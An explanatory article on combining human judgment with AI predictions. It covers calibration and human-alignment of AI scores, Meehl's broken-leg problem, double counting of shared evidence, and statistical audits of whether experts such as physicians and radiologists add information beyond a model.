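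But the best policy for the 130 invoices is not monotone. The clerk gives 30 of them a score of 40%. If the AI also gives one of these 40%, it is genuine 60% of the time and the company should pay it. If the AI gives it 90%, it is always fraudulent, so the clerk should trust the AI's higher score less than its lower one. A monotone policy can get at most 118 of the 130 right, four fewer than the best policy, because it cannot both pay when the two scores are 40% and refuse when one of them rises to 90%.

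Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which the AI is perfectly calibrated, the person's confidence rises with the true probability, and every monotone policy still falls short of the best one. This can happen even if the AI's score is the best that anyone could compute from the AI's inputs. Such a score is correct on average across all levels of the person's confidence, but it may be badly wrong among cases where the person has one particular level of confidence. Among those cases, a higher score may even go with a lower probability.

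Their remedy is to calibrate the AI's score separately at each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of *multicalibration*. For the invoices, this means replacing each AI score with the share of genuine invoices among those with the same pair of scores:

| Clerk's score | AI's original score | Genuine | AI's corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| 40% | 90% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
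| 90% | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 90 of 90 | 100% |

A higher corrected score now always means that the invoice is more likely to be genuine, and a company that follows it gets 122 right. To make this correction, the system needs the clerk's confidence before it gives its own score, as well as enough past outcomes at every level of that confidence. Because the corrected score already includes the clerk's judgment, comparing it with the clerk's confidence would count that judgment twice.

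A weaker property is enough for a monotone policy to be the best one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's scores human-aligned if cases where both the person and the AI are more confident of "yes" never have a lower chance of "yes". They also prove that the loss from using the best monotone policy is at most proportional to the size of the violation. The violation is large in the invoice example, where raising one score from 40% to 90% lowers the true probability from 60% to zero.

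### Does alignment matter in practice?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for violations in other researchers' data, which covered 15,063 answers from 471 people. These people judged the period of a painting, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, which US city a photograph showed, and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person stated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's score. At every level of initial confidence, people moved further towards "yes" when the AI's score was higher, as the theory assumes.

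The city task had only one violation of alignment, and it was the only task in which people's confidence after advice did better than the AI's score. The income task had the most violations, the largest of which was 30 percentage points. This fits the theory, but better alignment didn't always bring people closer to the AI's performance. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen "yes" case had a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. In the income task, the figure was 79.9% for people with the AI's help and 80.0% for the AI alone, so people nearly matched the AI despite the worst alignment. For paintings, where the largest violation was only 6 points, people reached 82.0%, well short of the AI's 86.7%.

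Each task also had only about 32 different questions. The researchers sorted the AI's scores into eight bands, which leaves about four questions per band, so one unusual painting or photograph could create a violation. They acknowledge that comparing four tasks cannot show that better alignment would improve decisions in any one of them.

Their card game, published in 2025, was designed to test this. Three groups of players had the same calibrated AI, and the computer controlled alignment by choosing which 21 cards to show each player. In the poorly aligned group, it favoured black cards when a pile held more red cards than the AI's score implied, and red cards when the pile held fewer. Players therefore tended to be less confident of red when red was more likely than the AI's score implied. The largest violation of alignment was 20 points in this group, 6 points in a group that saw a fair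 sample, and 10 points in a group whose cards were skewed the other way.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then looked at how often players' final choice was the colour that made up most of the pile. Players whose first guess was wrong switched to the right colour more often in the two better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. Players whose first guess was right were 1 or 2 points less likely to keep it in those groups.

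The problem in the theorem probably doesn't explain the 15 points. In the preprint's appendix, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well the best monotone policy would have done in each group and found hardly any difference. A simpler explanation is that the skewed cards in the poorly aligned group pulled players' first guesses towards the AI's score. The AI can't correct a wrong guess if it agrees with it, and the researchers did find fewer disagreements in that group.

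A fourth group tested the remedy. These players saw the same skewed cards as the poorly aligned group, but the AI's scores were corrected separately for each level of player confidence, using data from games by another 302 people. The largest violation fell from 20 points to 12. Players did about 2 points better both at correcting wrong first guesses and at keeping right ones, although the evidence that they corrected more wrong guesses was weak. So far, the gain in people is much smaller than the theory allows, but the researchers expect that a finer correction or more data would help more.

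Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that with perfect alignment, the best policy is a cutoff on the AI's score for each level of the person's confidence. A doubtful clerk might pay only if the AI's score is above 80%, while a fairly confident one might pay if it is above 30%. The card game has four levels of player confidence and 13 possible AI scores, so a learner who can rely on alignment has to find only four cutoffs, rather than the best answer for each of 52 pairs of scores.

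Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested learning algorithms by replaying data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed a higher AI score meant a higher chance of "yes" at each level of human confidence lost less while learning than one that made no such assumption, in all four card-game groups and in three of the four tasks. The income task was the exception, because the assumption did not reliably hold there. No people took part, so the test measures how hard the problem is, not how fast a person would learn. It also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, whereas a lender never finds out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

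### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Both theorems prove that bad cases exist, but neither shows how common they are. A rule that sometimes fails may still be the best one available for a particular job. When Koriat's pairs followed the more confident answer, they did better than their better member on some questions and worse on others. Always following the same party is reliable in the theorem's sense, but that party may be the less accurate one, and the theorem doesn't help identify which party is more accurate.

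The invoice example also doesn't justify preferring the less confident party. That policy works well there only because a mismatch means fraud, and it does badly when the conditions for the confidence-gap rule hold. Suppose two calibrated parties have independent evidence, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and each party is 90% sure in a random half of cases and 60% sure in the rest. Out of 1,000 cases, either party alone would be right in 750 on average. Following the more confident party would give 825 right answers on average, and following the less confident one would give 675.

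Both results also concern decisions based only on the two scores. A clerk may also know that the AI reads the letterhead but never sees the bank account, so it could not have noticed a mismatch. The clerk can then phone the supplier and ask whether its bank details have changed.

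## What can a person know that the model does not?

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical formulas with expert judgment on questions such as who would violate parole. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*, the formulas did at least as well as the experts in 19 of 20 comparisons. But Meehl also described a case where anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose it gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a forecaster then learns that the person is in hospital with a broken leg. The forecaster should predict that the person won't go, because the formula has no variable for broken legs.

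The formula's 90% means odds of 9 to 1. To reverse the prediction, a new fact must be more than nine times as common among people who stay away as among people who go, counting only people to whom the formula gives 90%. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. A headache might be only twice as common among those who stay away, which lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and doesn't justify an override.

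Meehl and another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, warned that experts find too many exceptions. Behavioral Scientist calls this "seeing broken legs everywhere", and it can reduce accuracy even when some of the exceptions are real. Suppose that among 1,000 people with a score of 90%, two have broken legs and 50 have headaches. Overriding the formula for the two with broken legs corrects two predictions. Overriding it for the 50 with headaches as well corrects about nine more, but makes about 41 correct predictions wrong.

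According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, the broken leg is special because it is objective, an observer can establish it with high accuracy, and it is closely tied to staying at home. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have such evidence.

### Where private information comes from

A person can know facts that never enter any database. In field studies described by Holstein and colleagues, teachers checked an AI system's recommendations about their students against the students' body language and what the students said about their difficulties, and sometimes decided that a recommendation didn't apply. At a child-maltreatment hotline, call workers who used other information alongside the AI's score were less likely to miss cases that needed attention than if they had relied on the score alone.

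A person can also know facts that are on record but that the model doesn't use. An algorithm may use only brain-wave signals to predict whether a comatose patient will recover after a cardiac arrest, while the doctor also has the results of other tests. The doctor may lose this advantage, because developers can add the test results to the model.

An event can also be too recent for the model's data, as the broken leg was. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, point out that people gain experience continuously, while developers may update a model only from time to time. They cite Sanders and Ritzman, who found that combining statistical forecasts with the predictions of someone who knew the context could improve accuracy. For example, a salesperson may have heard that a large customer went bankrupt this morning, which a sales forecast calculated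 from last year's figures can't take into account.

Sometimes the person knows that one of the model's inputs is wrong. In one child-welfare agency, for example, a technical fault distorted the risk scores. Similarly, if a laboratory has swapped two blood samples, the AI's 90% may be a good estimate for a patient with those results, but the results belong to someone else. The mistake is a reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't show that the opposite answer is right. If possible, the person should correct the input and run the model again. Otherwise, they have to judge the case on the remaining evidence.

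An impression that a person can't put into words is the hardest kind of knowledge to assess. An experienced nurse may feel that a patient is getting worse without being able to say why. Holstein and colleagues note that such judgments are hard to write down without losing details that matter, which is one reason models lack them. Nobody can easily count how often "something seems wrong" precedes a bad outcome if each nurse means something different by it. But a hospital can record which decision the nurse was inclined to make, and that inclination can be evidence.

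### How a leaning can be evidence

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary casino. It has two slot machines with lights that blink half of the time, and half of the players are drunk. Which machine a player leans towards depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, although the players don't know this. The casino knows, and has set the machines to pay least when players follow their leaning.

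| Player | Lights | Player leans towards | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

All four situations are equally common. Players who follow their leaning win 15% of the time. A government inspector who assigns players to machines at random finds that both machines pay out 30% of the time, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either one. But players who lean towards one machine and play the other win 45% of the time. An adviser who can't observe drunkenness or blinking lights can still learn something about them from a player's leaning.

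Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose choosing the action with the best expected result *among people with this leaning*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximises E[Y_a | X = x], where x is what the person is inclined to do and Y_a is the result if they do *a*. In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the leaning finished about 150 wins behind the best policy. One that used the leaning finished 11 behind, and one that also started with data on how players fared when they followed their leaning finished about one behind.

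The casino is an extreme case because the leaning is always wrong, but it shows that an intuition can be worth recording even if it's a bad guide to action. A doctor's leaning is hopefully right more often, and a rule that takes it as an input could then do better than both the doctor and a rule based only on the records.

In a made-up example, 400 patients with the same disease fall into four groups of 100. The records show each patient's age. The doctor also forms an impression of each patient and leans towards or against giving a drug.

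| Patients | Doctor's leaning | Would recover with the drug | Would recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Give it | 80 | 60 |
| Older | Don't give it | 50 | 70 |
| Younger | Give it | 90 | 70 |
| Younger | Don't give it | 80 | 70 |

A rule based on age alone can lead to at most 300 recoveries. The drug makes no difference to older patients on average, so 130 of them recover either way, and 170 younger patients recover if every younger patient gets it. A doctor who follows her leaning achieves 310. Under a rule that uses both, older patients are treated according to the doctor's leaning, every younger patient gets the drug, and 320 patients recover.

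Stensrud and colleagues studied treatment rules that take the clinician's intended choice as an input. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) explains that such rules have been called "superoptimal" because they can improve on the best rule that uses only the recorded data. The best such rule can't do worse than the clinician or the records-based rule, since it could always make the same choices as either.

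To find the rule, Bareinboim and colleagues suggest asking doctors which treatment they intend to give, then randomising the treatment among cases with the same intended choice. Hospital records show what happened to patients who got the treatment their doctor favoured, but not what would have happened otherwise, and an ordinary randomised trial doesn't record what the doctor would have chosen. In the example, this method would reveal that the drug helps those older patients to whom the doctor would have given it and harms the rest.

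*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical. It proposes learning instead from whether patients actually took their assigned treatment, which partly reveals hidden differences between them. According to *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, once an algorithm makes all the decisions, people have little incentive to state a choice or even think about it, because it will have no effect. Their leanings would then lose much of their value as evidence. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality, since a fully autonomous system is convenient but may perform worse if it discards what people would have told it.

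### When the AI already has the person's evidence

A person may also mistake information the AI has already used for private information, or treat the AI's answer as new evidence when it isn't. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and a doctor and an AI read the same X-ray. It shows a shadow that is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, so the AI reports odds of illness of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The doctor also examines the patient and finds a sign that is six times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones, whatever the X-ray shows. Together, the two findings give odds of illness of 4 to 6, or a probability of 40%, so she is 60% sure that the patient is healthy.

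Her estimate already accounts for everything the AI knows, so seeing the AI's 80% should not change it. If she treats that 80% as an independent opinion, she multiplies her odds by 4 again and gets 73% for "ill". She then gives up an override that was more likely than not to be right, because she counted the X-ray twice.

Double counting can be worse when the two agree. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of ill people and 1% of healthy ones. In a population of 100,000, each flags 70 ill people and 999 healthy ones, so only 6.5% of the people each one flags are ill. If their evidence is independent, about 49 ill people and 10 healthy ones receive both flags, so a person with two flags has an 83% chance of being ill. If the AI's flag instead repeats the doctor's, because both come from the same shadow on the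 same scan, the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who takes the second flag as confirmation will believe it is 83%.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Amin and colleagues use a model in which the evidence consists of many small clues of equal value, some seen by the person, some by the AI and some by both. If the AI uses 30 clues and the person has seen 20 of them, the information overlap is 67%. The person in the model knows how accurate each party is, but treats the two sets of clues as if they did not overlap.

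The net effect of the AI's help is then the value of its new information minus the harm from the person's double counting. The table shows who makes the smallest average squared error at three levels of overlap. An AI's strength is the number of clues it uses relative to the number the person uses. The table assumes that the person's clues together are worth as much as what was known before anyone looked at the case. The cutoffs follow from the researchers' formulas.

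| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI up to 1.5 times as strong | AI stronger than that |
| 67% | AI less than 0.7 times as strong | AI 0.7 to 1.1 times as strong | AI stronger than that |
| 85% | AI weaker than the person | Never | AI stronger than the person |

At high overlap, the person would always do better by either ignoring the AI or leaving the decision to it. Double counting does modest harm in this setup. With 85% overlap and an AI half as strong as the person, it raises the person's average squared error by about 7%.

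Improving the AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if a better model draws more clues from the same pool of data, the share of its clues that the person already knows stays roughly constant. That share changes if the AI gets a new kind of data, such as from a new sensor, or if the person starts paying attention to different things. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with the person's help at every level of overlap. In the paper's theoretical model, this happens only because the person double-counts the clues they share with the AI. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would always add something if they had at least one clue the AI lacked.

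The thresholds shouldn't be applied to a real clinic, where nobody can count the clues and people also make other mistakes, such as giving the AI too little weight. But an experiment supports the idea that overlap matters separately from accuracy. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested two AIs that predicted house prices about equally well. How much each one helped people depended on how much its information complemented theirs. With the more complementary AI, people's average error fell by 6.0 percentage points without an explanation and by 6.9 with an explanation that highlighted the information the AI could add.

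### A photograph that the AI lacked

Hemmer and colleagues tested private information directly by showing some people photographs that the AI did not have. They trained a small statistical model to predict a house's asking price from its street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Then 101 participants recruited online priced 15 houses. All of them saw the same facts as the AI, and 48 also saw a photograph of each house. For each house, participants gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then adjusted the AI's as they thought best.

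| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Even with the photograph, people on their own were much less accurate than the AI. But when they had the AI's estimates, they improved on them by about $15,000 on average, because they could sometimes see from the photograph that an estimate was too high or too low. Without the photograph, the improvement was about $3,000, which could have been chance. A person can therefore be less accurate than an AI overall and still improve its estimates. However, the photograph helped people far more when they worked alone (by about $51,000) than when they had the AI (by about $12,000).

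With the photograph, always choosing the closer of the participant's own estimate and the AI's would have made the average error $61,970 smaller than the AI's. Participants captured 45% of this potential gain, or $27,860, in cases where their own estimates were closer. Their other adjustments lost a net $12,789, leaving the gain of about $15,000. Without the photograph, they captured 34% of a smaller potential gain, and their other adjustments lost most of what they had captured. The photograph therefore increased the potential gain and also helped participants judge when to depart from the AI's estimate.

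The experiment deliberately gave participants private information, a photograph of the house that the AI did not have. Many current AI systems can read photographs, so a house seller could remove much of this advantage by giving the AI the picture. Outside the experiment, people would also have to work out what information the AI lacked, whereas the photograph was an obvious addition.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether it helps to remind people which facts an AI lacks. Their 664 participants predicted house prices from eight facts, some of which the AI didn't have. With the AI's help, participants made more accurate predictions than the AI did alone. Prompts about the missing facts made people more likely to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment, but didn't make them more accurate. Less experienced participants did worse if they learned about the missing facts only during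 training, though reminders of the specific facts during the task offset this. Telling people only that an AI's information is incomplete may encourage them to adjust its answers without showing them how.

People can also contribute without extra facts if they interpret the same evidence differently from the AI. In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues had 144 people classify distorted images with the help of one of two AIs. One had ordinary training, and the researchers had trained the other to do well on images that people found difficult. Both AIs were wrong on 27% of the images, and people alone were wrong on about 30%. People working with the ordinary AI were wrong on 25%, while those working with the other AI were wrong on 15%.

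### A few relevant facts or many standard ones?

Doctors and interviewers often say that they can ask about whatever matters for a particular person, while a model uses the same inputs for everyone. For instance, dizziness can mean something different if a patient is fasting, and a model without an input for fasting would miss this. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) studies how much this advantage is worth.

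In their theory, each person has yes-or-no traits that fully determine the outcome. The human evaluator and the AI both know some standard traits. The AI also sees a large, fixed share of the remaining traits, while the human sees a smaller share chosen to suit the person being evaluated. To favour the human, the researchers assume this choice is always the best possible. They define the value of context as how much the chosen traits improve the result over knowing only the standard ones.

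If nobody knows in advance what the non-standard traits mean, the average value of context provably shrinks towards zero as the number of traits grows. Someone who wants an accurate evaluation should then prefer the AI once there are enough traits. Under mild conditions, 14 traits or more are enough if the human sees 10% of them and the AI sees 90%.

A simple version of the case with 14 traits shows why. Suppose none of the traits is standard and each combination of traits has its own outcome, unrelated to the others. The human sees one trait, so her best estimate is the average outcome over the 8,192 possible combinations of the other 13. Averages over that many combinations are nearly the same, so even the most revealing of the 14 traits typically moves her estimate by only 1 or 2% of the usual spread in outcomes. The AI sees 12 traits and averages over four combinations, so its estimates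 vary about half as much as the outcomes. With more traits, the human has more to choose from, but the number of combinations she can't tell apart grows faster.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody knows beforehand which traits matter or how. Iakovlev and Liang describe two situations in which context can win:

- A few traits carry nearly all the information, and the person can reveal them all. If only ten non-standard facts about a job candidate matter, and an interview can cover all ten, seeing thousands of others gives the AI no advantage.
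- Someone already knows what a particular trait means. A patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease, and telling the doctor can change the diagnosis substantially.

They also find that some people should prefer the human for a reason unrelated to accuracy. A risk-averse worker whose pay depends on the evaluation may want a less informed evaluator, whose judgments vary less.

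Iakovlev and Liang's theorem doesn't cover the broken leg, because it explicitly leaves out information that only the human can have. Everyone knows how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema, but the formula has no access to that fact. The theorem does count against the vaguer claim that talking to someone will usually reveal a detail important enough to outweigh all the information the model has about them. The balance can also shift as knowledge improves. An AI may diagnose a disease from thousands of scan features that nobody can interpret. If researchers later find that a handful of those features carry most of the information, a doctor could learn to check them and would have less reason to defer to the AI.

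## How can we test whether human judgment adds to a model?

An organisation can check whether its experts have information that its model lacks if it has kept the model's inputs, the experts' judgments and the outcomes. Experts who are much less accurate than a model can still improve its predictions, as the people with photographs of houses did, so comparing how often each is right is not enough.

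Suppose a car dealer wants to predict how far each used car's price will be from the average, in thousands of dollars. One part of the difference depends on the car's records, such as age and mileage, and is −10, −2, 2 or 10. The other part depends on the engine and is −1 or 1. All eight combinations are equally common. A model that sees only the records predicts the first part exactly but misses the second, so it is always off by $1,000.

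Two mechanics also make crude predictions. One reads the records and listens to the engine, then adds 1 for each that is good and subtracts 1 for each that is bad. The other reads only the records and says 1 if they are good and −1 if they are bad.

| Who predicts | Average squared error alone | Average squared error combined with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | |
| Mechanic who listens to the engine | 41 | 0 |
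| Mechanic who reads only the records | 42 | 1 |

The mechanics are about equally inaccurate, and both do far worse than the model. But anyone who knows the records can work out from the listening mechanic's answer whether the engine is good, which is information the model lacks, while the other mechanic's answer adds nothing. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Auditing for Human Expertise* to show that accuracy can't separate the two kinds of expert.

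Comparing accuracy can also overstate what an expert adds. An expert who beats a badly built model may only be making better use of the same inputs, in which case a better model would match them.

We can test whether an expert adds to a model by checking whether the expert's predictions are still associated with outcomes among cases with the same model inputs. If the expert has nothing to add, the expert's prediction Ŷ is independent of the outcome Y given the model's inputs X. Alur and colleagues test that hypothesis, and rejecting it is evidence that the expert has information that X doesn't contain.

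### Swapping predictions between identical cases

The audit has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, using each case only once.
2. Add up the expert's errors on the paired cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are. Add up the errors again, and repeat the whole round many times.
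4. Find the share of rounds in which the swapped predictions did at least as well as the real ones, settling ties by coin toss. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

If two patients have identical inputs and the expert knows nothing else about them, chance determines which patient got which prediction, so swapping the expert's two predictions does no harm on average. If swapping usually makes the predictions worse, the expert was using something outside the inputs to tell the patients apart.

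Alur and colleagues ran the audit on 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician decided whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated admission as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

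The physicians' decisions were right 55% of the time, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. Some of that gap reflects the physicians' caution. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome. This included 99% of the patients who had bad outcomes, compared with 73% under the rule. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone with a score above 1, included 98% of those patients and was right 60% of the time, still slightly more often than the physicians.

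The physicians nevertheless passed the audit. A swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The table counts those pairs. The inputs matched exactly in all but 265 pairs in the last row, which were close matches.

| Pairs compared | Pairs that affect the result | Of these, physicians admitted the right patient in | p-value |
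|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

In the 1,000-pair version, the physicians chose correctly in 42 of the 44 pairs where swapping their decisions would change the number of errors. If they knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, they would have a 50% chance of choosing correctly in each of those pairs, and the chance of getting 42 or more right would be about 1 in 18 billion. Alur and colleagues used 1,000 rounds of swapping, which can't produce a p-value much below 0.001. The result doesn't depend on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless admission, because each of these swaps either adds one of each or removes one of each.

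The physicians may have asked about things the score leaves out, such as blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and may not appear in a patient's electronic record.

Some of the 42 could have another explanation. Urgent hospital treatment counts as a bad outcome, and only admitted patients can receive it straight away. If specialists sometimes treated people who would have recovered at home, those admissions would look correct afterwards. Alur and colleagues point out that emergency physicians decided on admission while other specialists usually decided on treatment, and that the data include patients who were sent home and came back. These facts reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

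A low p-value also doesn't measure how much the physicians add. They admitted so many people that they rarely treated two identical patients differently, and 956 of the 1,000 pairs had no effect on the result. A high p-value can be just as misleading. With only 100 pairs, the same physicians would have narrowly failed the audit at the usual 5% level.

Close matches are riskier than exact ones, because an expert could tell two slightly different patients apart from the inputs alone. Alur and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often this leads to a false alarm, but the limit weakens quickly. If, in the worst of 500 pairs, the inputs alone make the expert's actual predictions 50.1% likely and the swapped ones 49.9% likely, the upper limit rises by 39 percentage points. The audit in this form is not much use for X-rays, where no two images are identical.

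### Groups that a class of models cannot separate

The audit gives one answer for all patients together, but a hospital would also like to know which patients benefit from a physician's judgment. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) examined this in a random 80% of the bleeding patients, or 2,893 people. Sorting them by the nine inputs produced 669 groups averaging about four patients each. Four patients are too few to show whether a physician's judgment helps, and 669 separate tests at the 5% level would produce about 33 false alarms if the physicians knew nothing beyond those inputs.

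Grouping patients by risk score gives larger groups than matching them on all nine inputs. The physicians' decisions were still associated with the outcomes at most scores, but this shows only that their judgment adds information to that particular score. A better formula using the same nine inputs might make their judgment unnecessary.

As a compromise, the analyst can sort cases into indistinguishable groups. This means choosing a class of models, such as all decision trees with at most three questions, and forming groups within which no model in that class can distinguish cases where the outcome is likely from cases where it is unlikely.

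| Patients in a group share | Number of groups | If physicians can tell them apart, they add to |
|---|---|---|
| All nine inputs | 669 | Any model that uses only those inputs |
| A group that no three-question tree can split usefully | 7 | Any three-question tree |
| The same risk score | At most 24 | That score |

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, define such groups using the covariance of two quantities, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If F is the class of models, a set of cases S is α-indistinguishable when

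|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every model f in F.

For example, suppose that 50 of 100 patients are ill, and a model predicts illness for 30 of those 50 and for 20 of the healthy ones. The average product of the prediction and the outcome is 0.30, and the product of their averages is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.05. If α is 0.01, this model can't belong to the class. Any model in the class that predicts illness for half of the group can be right about at most 52 of the 100 patients.

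The analyst next divides all the cases into groups of this kind. With a short list of models, the analyst can group cases that get nearly the same score from each model. A model whose scores barely vary within a group can't distinguish between the cases in that group. If each model's scores in the group span at most 4 percentage points, for instance, the covariance can't exceed 0.01.

A class such as "all three-question trees" has too many members to list, so the researchers use a boosting algorithm by Globus-Harris and colleagues, which builds a prediction in stages. The algorithm sorts cases into bins by predicted value. For each bin, it searches the class for a model that would noticeably reduce the squared error. If it finds one, it updates the predictions and sorts the cases again. It stops when no model in the class noticeably improves the predictions in any bin, and the final bins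 become the groups.

### Where the guaranteed gain comes from

The analyst then fits a straight line within each group to predict the outcome from the expert's prediction. If the two are unrelated in that group, the line is flat and the expert's prediction doesn't change the estimate. Otherwise, it changes the estimate by an amount that depends on how informative the expert's predictions have been in that group.

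Fitting one line for all cases could hide what the expert knows. For example, a doctor might see 100 high-risk patients, of whom 80 are ill, and 100 low-risk patients, of whom 20 are ill. She believes the risk score exaggerates, so she overcorrects. She calls 30 of the high-risk patients ill, and 28 of them are. She calls 70 of the low-risk patients ill, and 18 of them are. Overall she is right 46% of the time, worse than a coin toss. But within the high-risk group, 93% of the patients she calls ill are ill, compared with 74% of the rest. Within the low-risk group, the figures are 26% and 7%.

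Alur and colleagues prove that, in every group,

error using the expert + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α,

where "error" is the average squared error and the covariance is the one within the group. So the expert's contribution is worth at least four times the squared covariance, less a margin of 2α for the fact that the group is only approximately indistinguishable.

The four follows from a short argument:

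- Without the expert, one could give every case in the group the group's average outcome. No model in the class has an error more than 2α below that.
- Fitting a line on the expert's predictions reduces the error by exactly Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of those predictions.
- The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most one quarter, a fact known as Popoviciu's inequality. It reaches a quarter when half of them are 0 and half are 1. Dividing by at most a quarter is the same as multiplying by at least four.

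Suppose a physician assessing the same group of 100 patients, 50 of them ill, says "ill" for 35 of the ill and 15 of the healthy. Predicting a 50% chance of illness for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.25. Among the patients the physician calls ill, 70% are ill, and among the others, 30% are. Predicting 70% and 30% for these two groups reduces the error to 0.21. The covariance between the physician's calls and actual illness is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, and four times its square is 0.04, which equals the reduction. If α is 0.01, predictions based on the physician's judgment have an average squared error at least 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 lower than that of any model in the class.

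The covariance also works as a test. For classes of models that answer only yes or no, the researchers prove that if some model in the class accounted for everything the expert's prediction reveals about the outcome, the covariance between the two would be at most the square root of α/2. When α is 0.01, that limit is about 0.07. The physician's covariance is 0.10, so no model in the class accounts for everything this physician's prediction reveals. The guaranteed gain becomes positive at the same cutoff.

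### X-rays that eight algorithms called positive

Alur and colleagues applied the method to detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Their class of models was eight leading algorithms from a public competition, trained on 224,316 X-rays. Eight radiologists had also read the 500 images. The majority view of five of them counted as the truth, and the other three were the experts being tested. Over all 500 X-rays, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the radiologists and the algorithms.

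All eight algorithms labeled 148 of the X-rays "ill", so none of them can distinguish the ill patients in this group from the healthy ones. The radiologists could, to some extent. The researchers report what percentage of the ill patients and of the healthy patients each radiologist identified correctly, and those percentages fit a group of 106 ill and 42 healthy patients. The counts below are reconstructed from the percentages.

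| | Ill patients called ill (of 106) | Healthy patients called healthy (of 42) | Total right (of 148) | Share ill when the answer is "ill" | Share ill when the answer is "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 | 72% | |
| Radiologist A | 89 (84.0%) | 18 (42.9%) | 107 | 79% | 49% |
| Radiologist B | 77 (72.6%) | 20 (47.6%) | 97 | 78% | 59% |
| Radiologist C | 99 (93.4%) | 8 (19.0%) | 107 | 74% | 47% |

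Copying radiologist A or C gives one more correct diagnosis than always saying "ill", and copying radiologist B gives nine fewer. But all three radiologists' answers are informative. When B says "healthy", for example, the chance of illness falls from 72% to 59%. The patient is still more likely to be ill than not, so copying B's answer is a mistake.

The line-fitting step avoids that mistake by turning B's "healthy" into "59% likely to be ill". The researchers didn't use this step here and instead compared the radiologists' raw answers with the algorithms'. On the reconstructed counts, line-fitting would reduce the average squared error from 0.203 to 0.187 with radiologist A's answers and to 0.196 with B's or C's. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from fitting and testing on the same patients. A's covariance guarantees a reduction of at least 0.012. The actual reduction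 is 0.016 because A said "ill" for most of the group, which makes the variance of A's answers less than a quarter.

A hospital could identify this group in advance, since membership depends only on the algorithms' answers, and send those X-rays, about 30% of the total, to a radiologist. For two of the four other conditions in the data, at least two of the radiologists also outperformed the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients. For the remaining two conditions, the sample was too small to tell.

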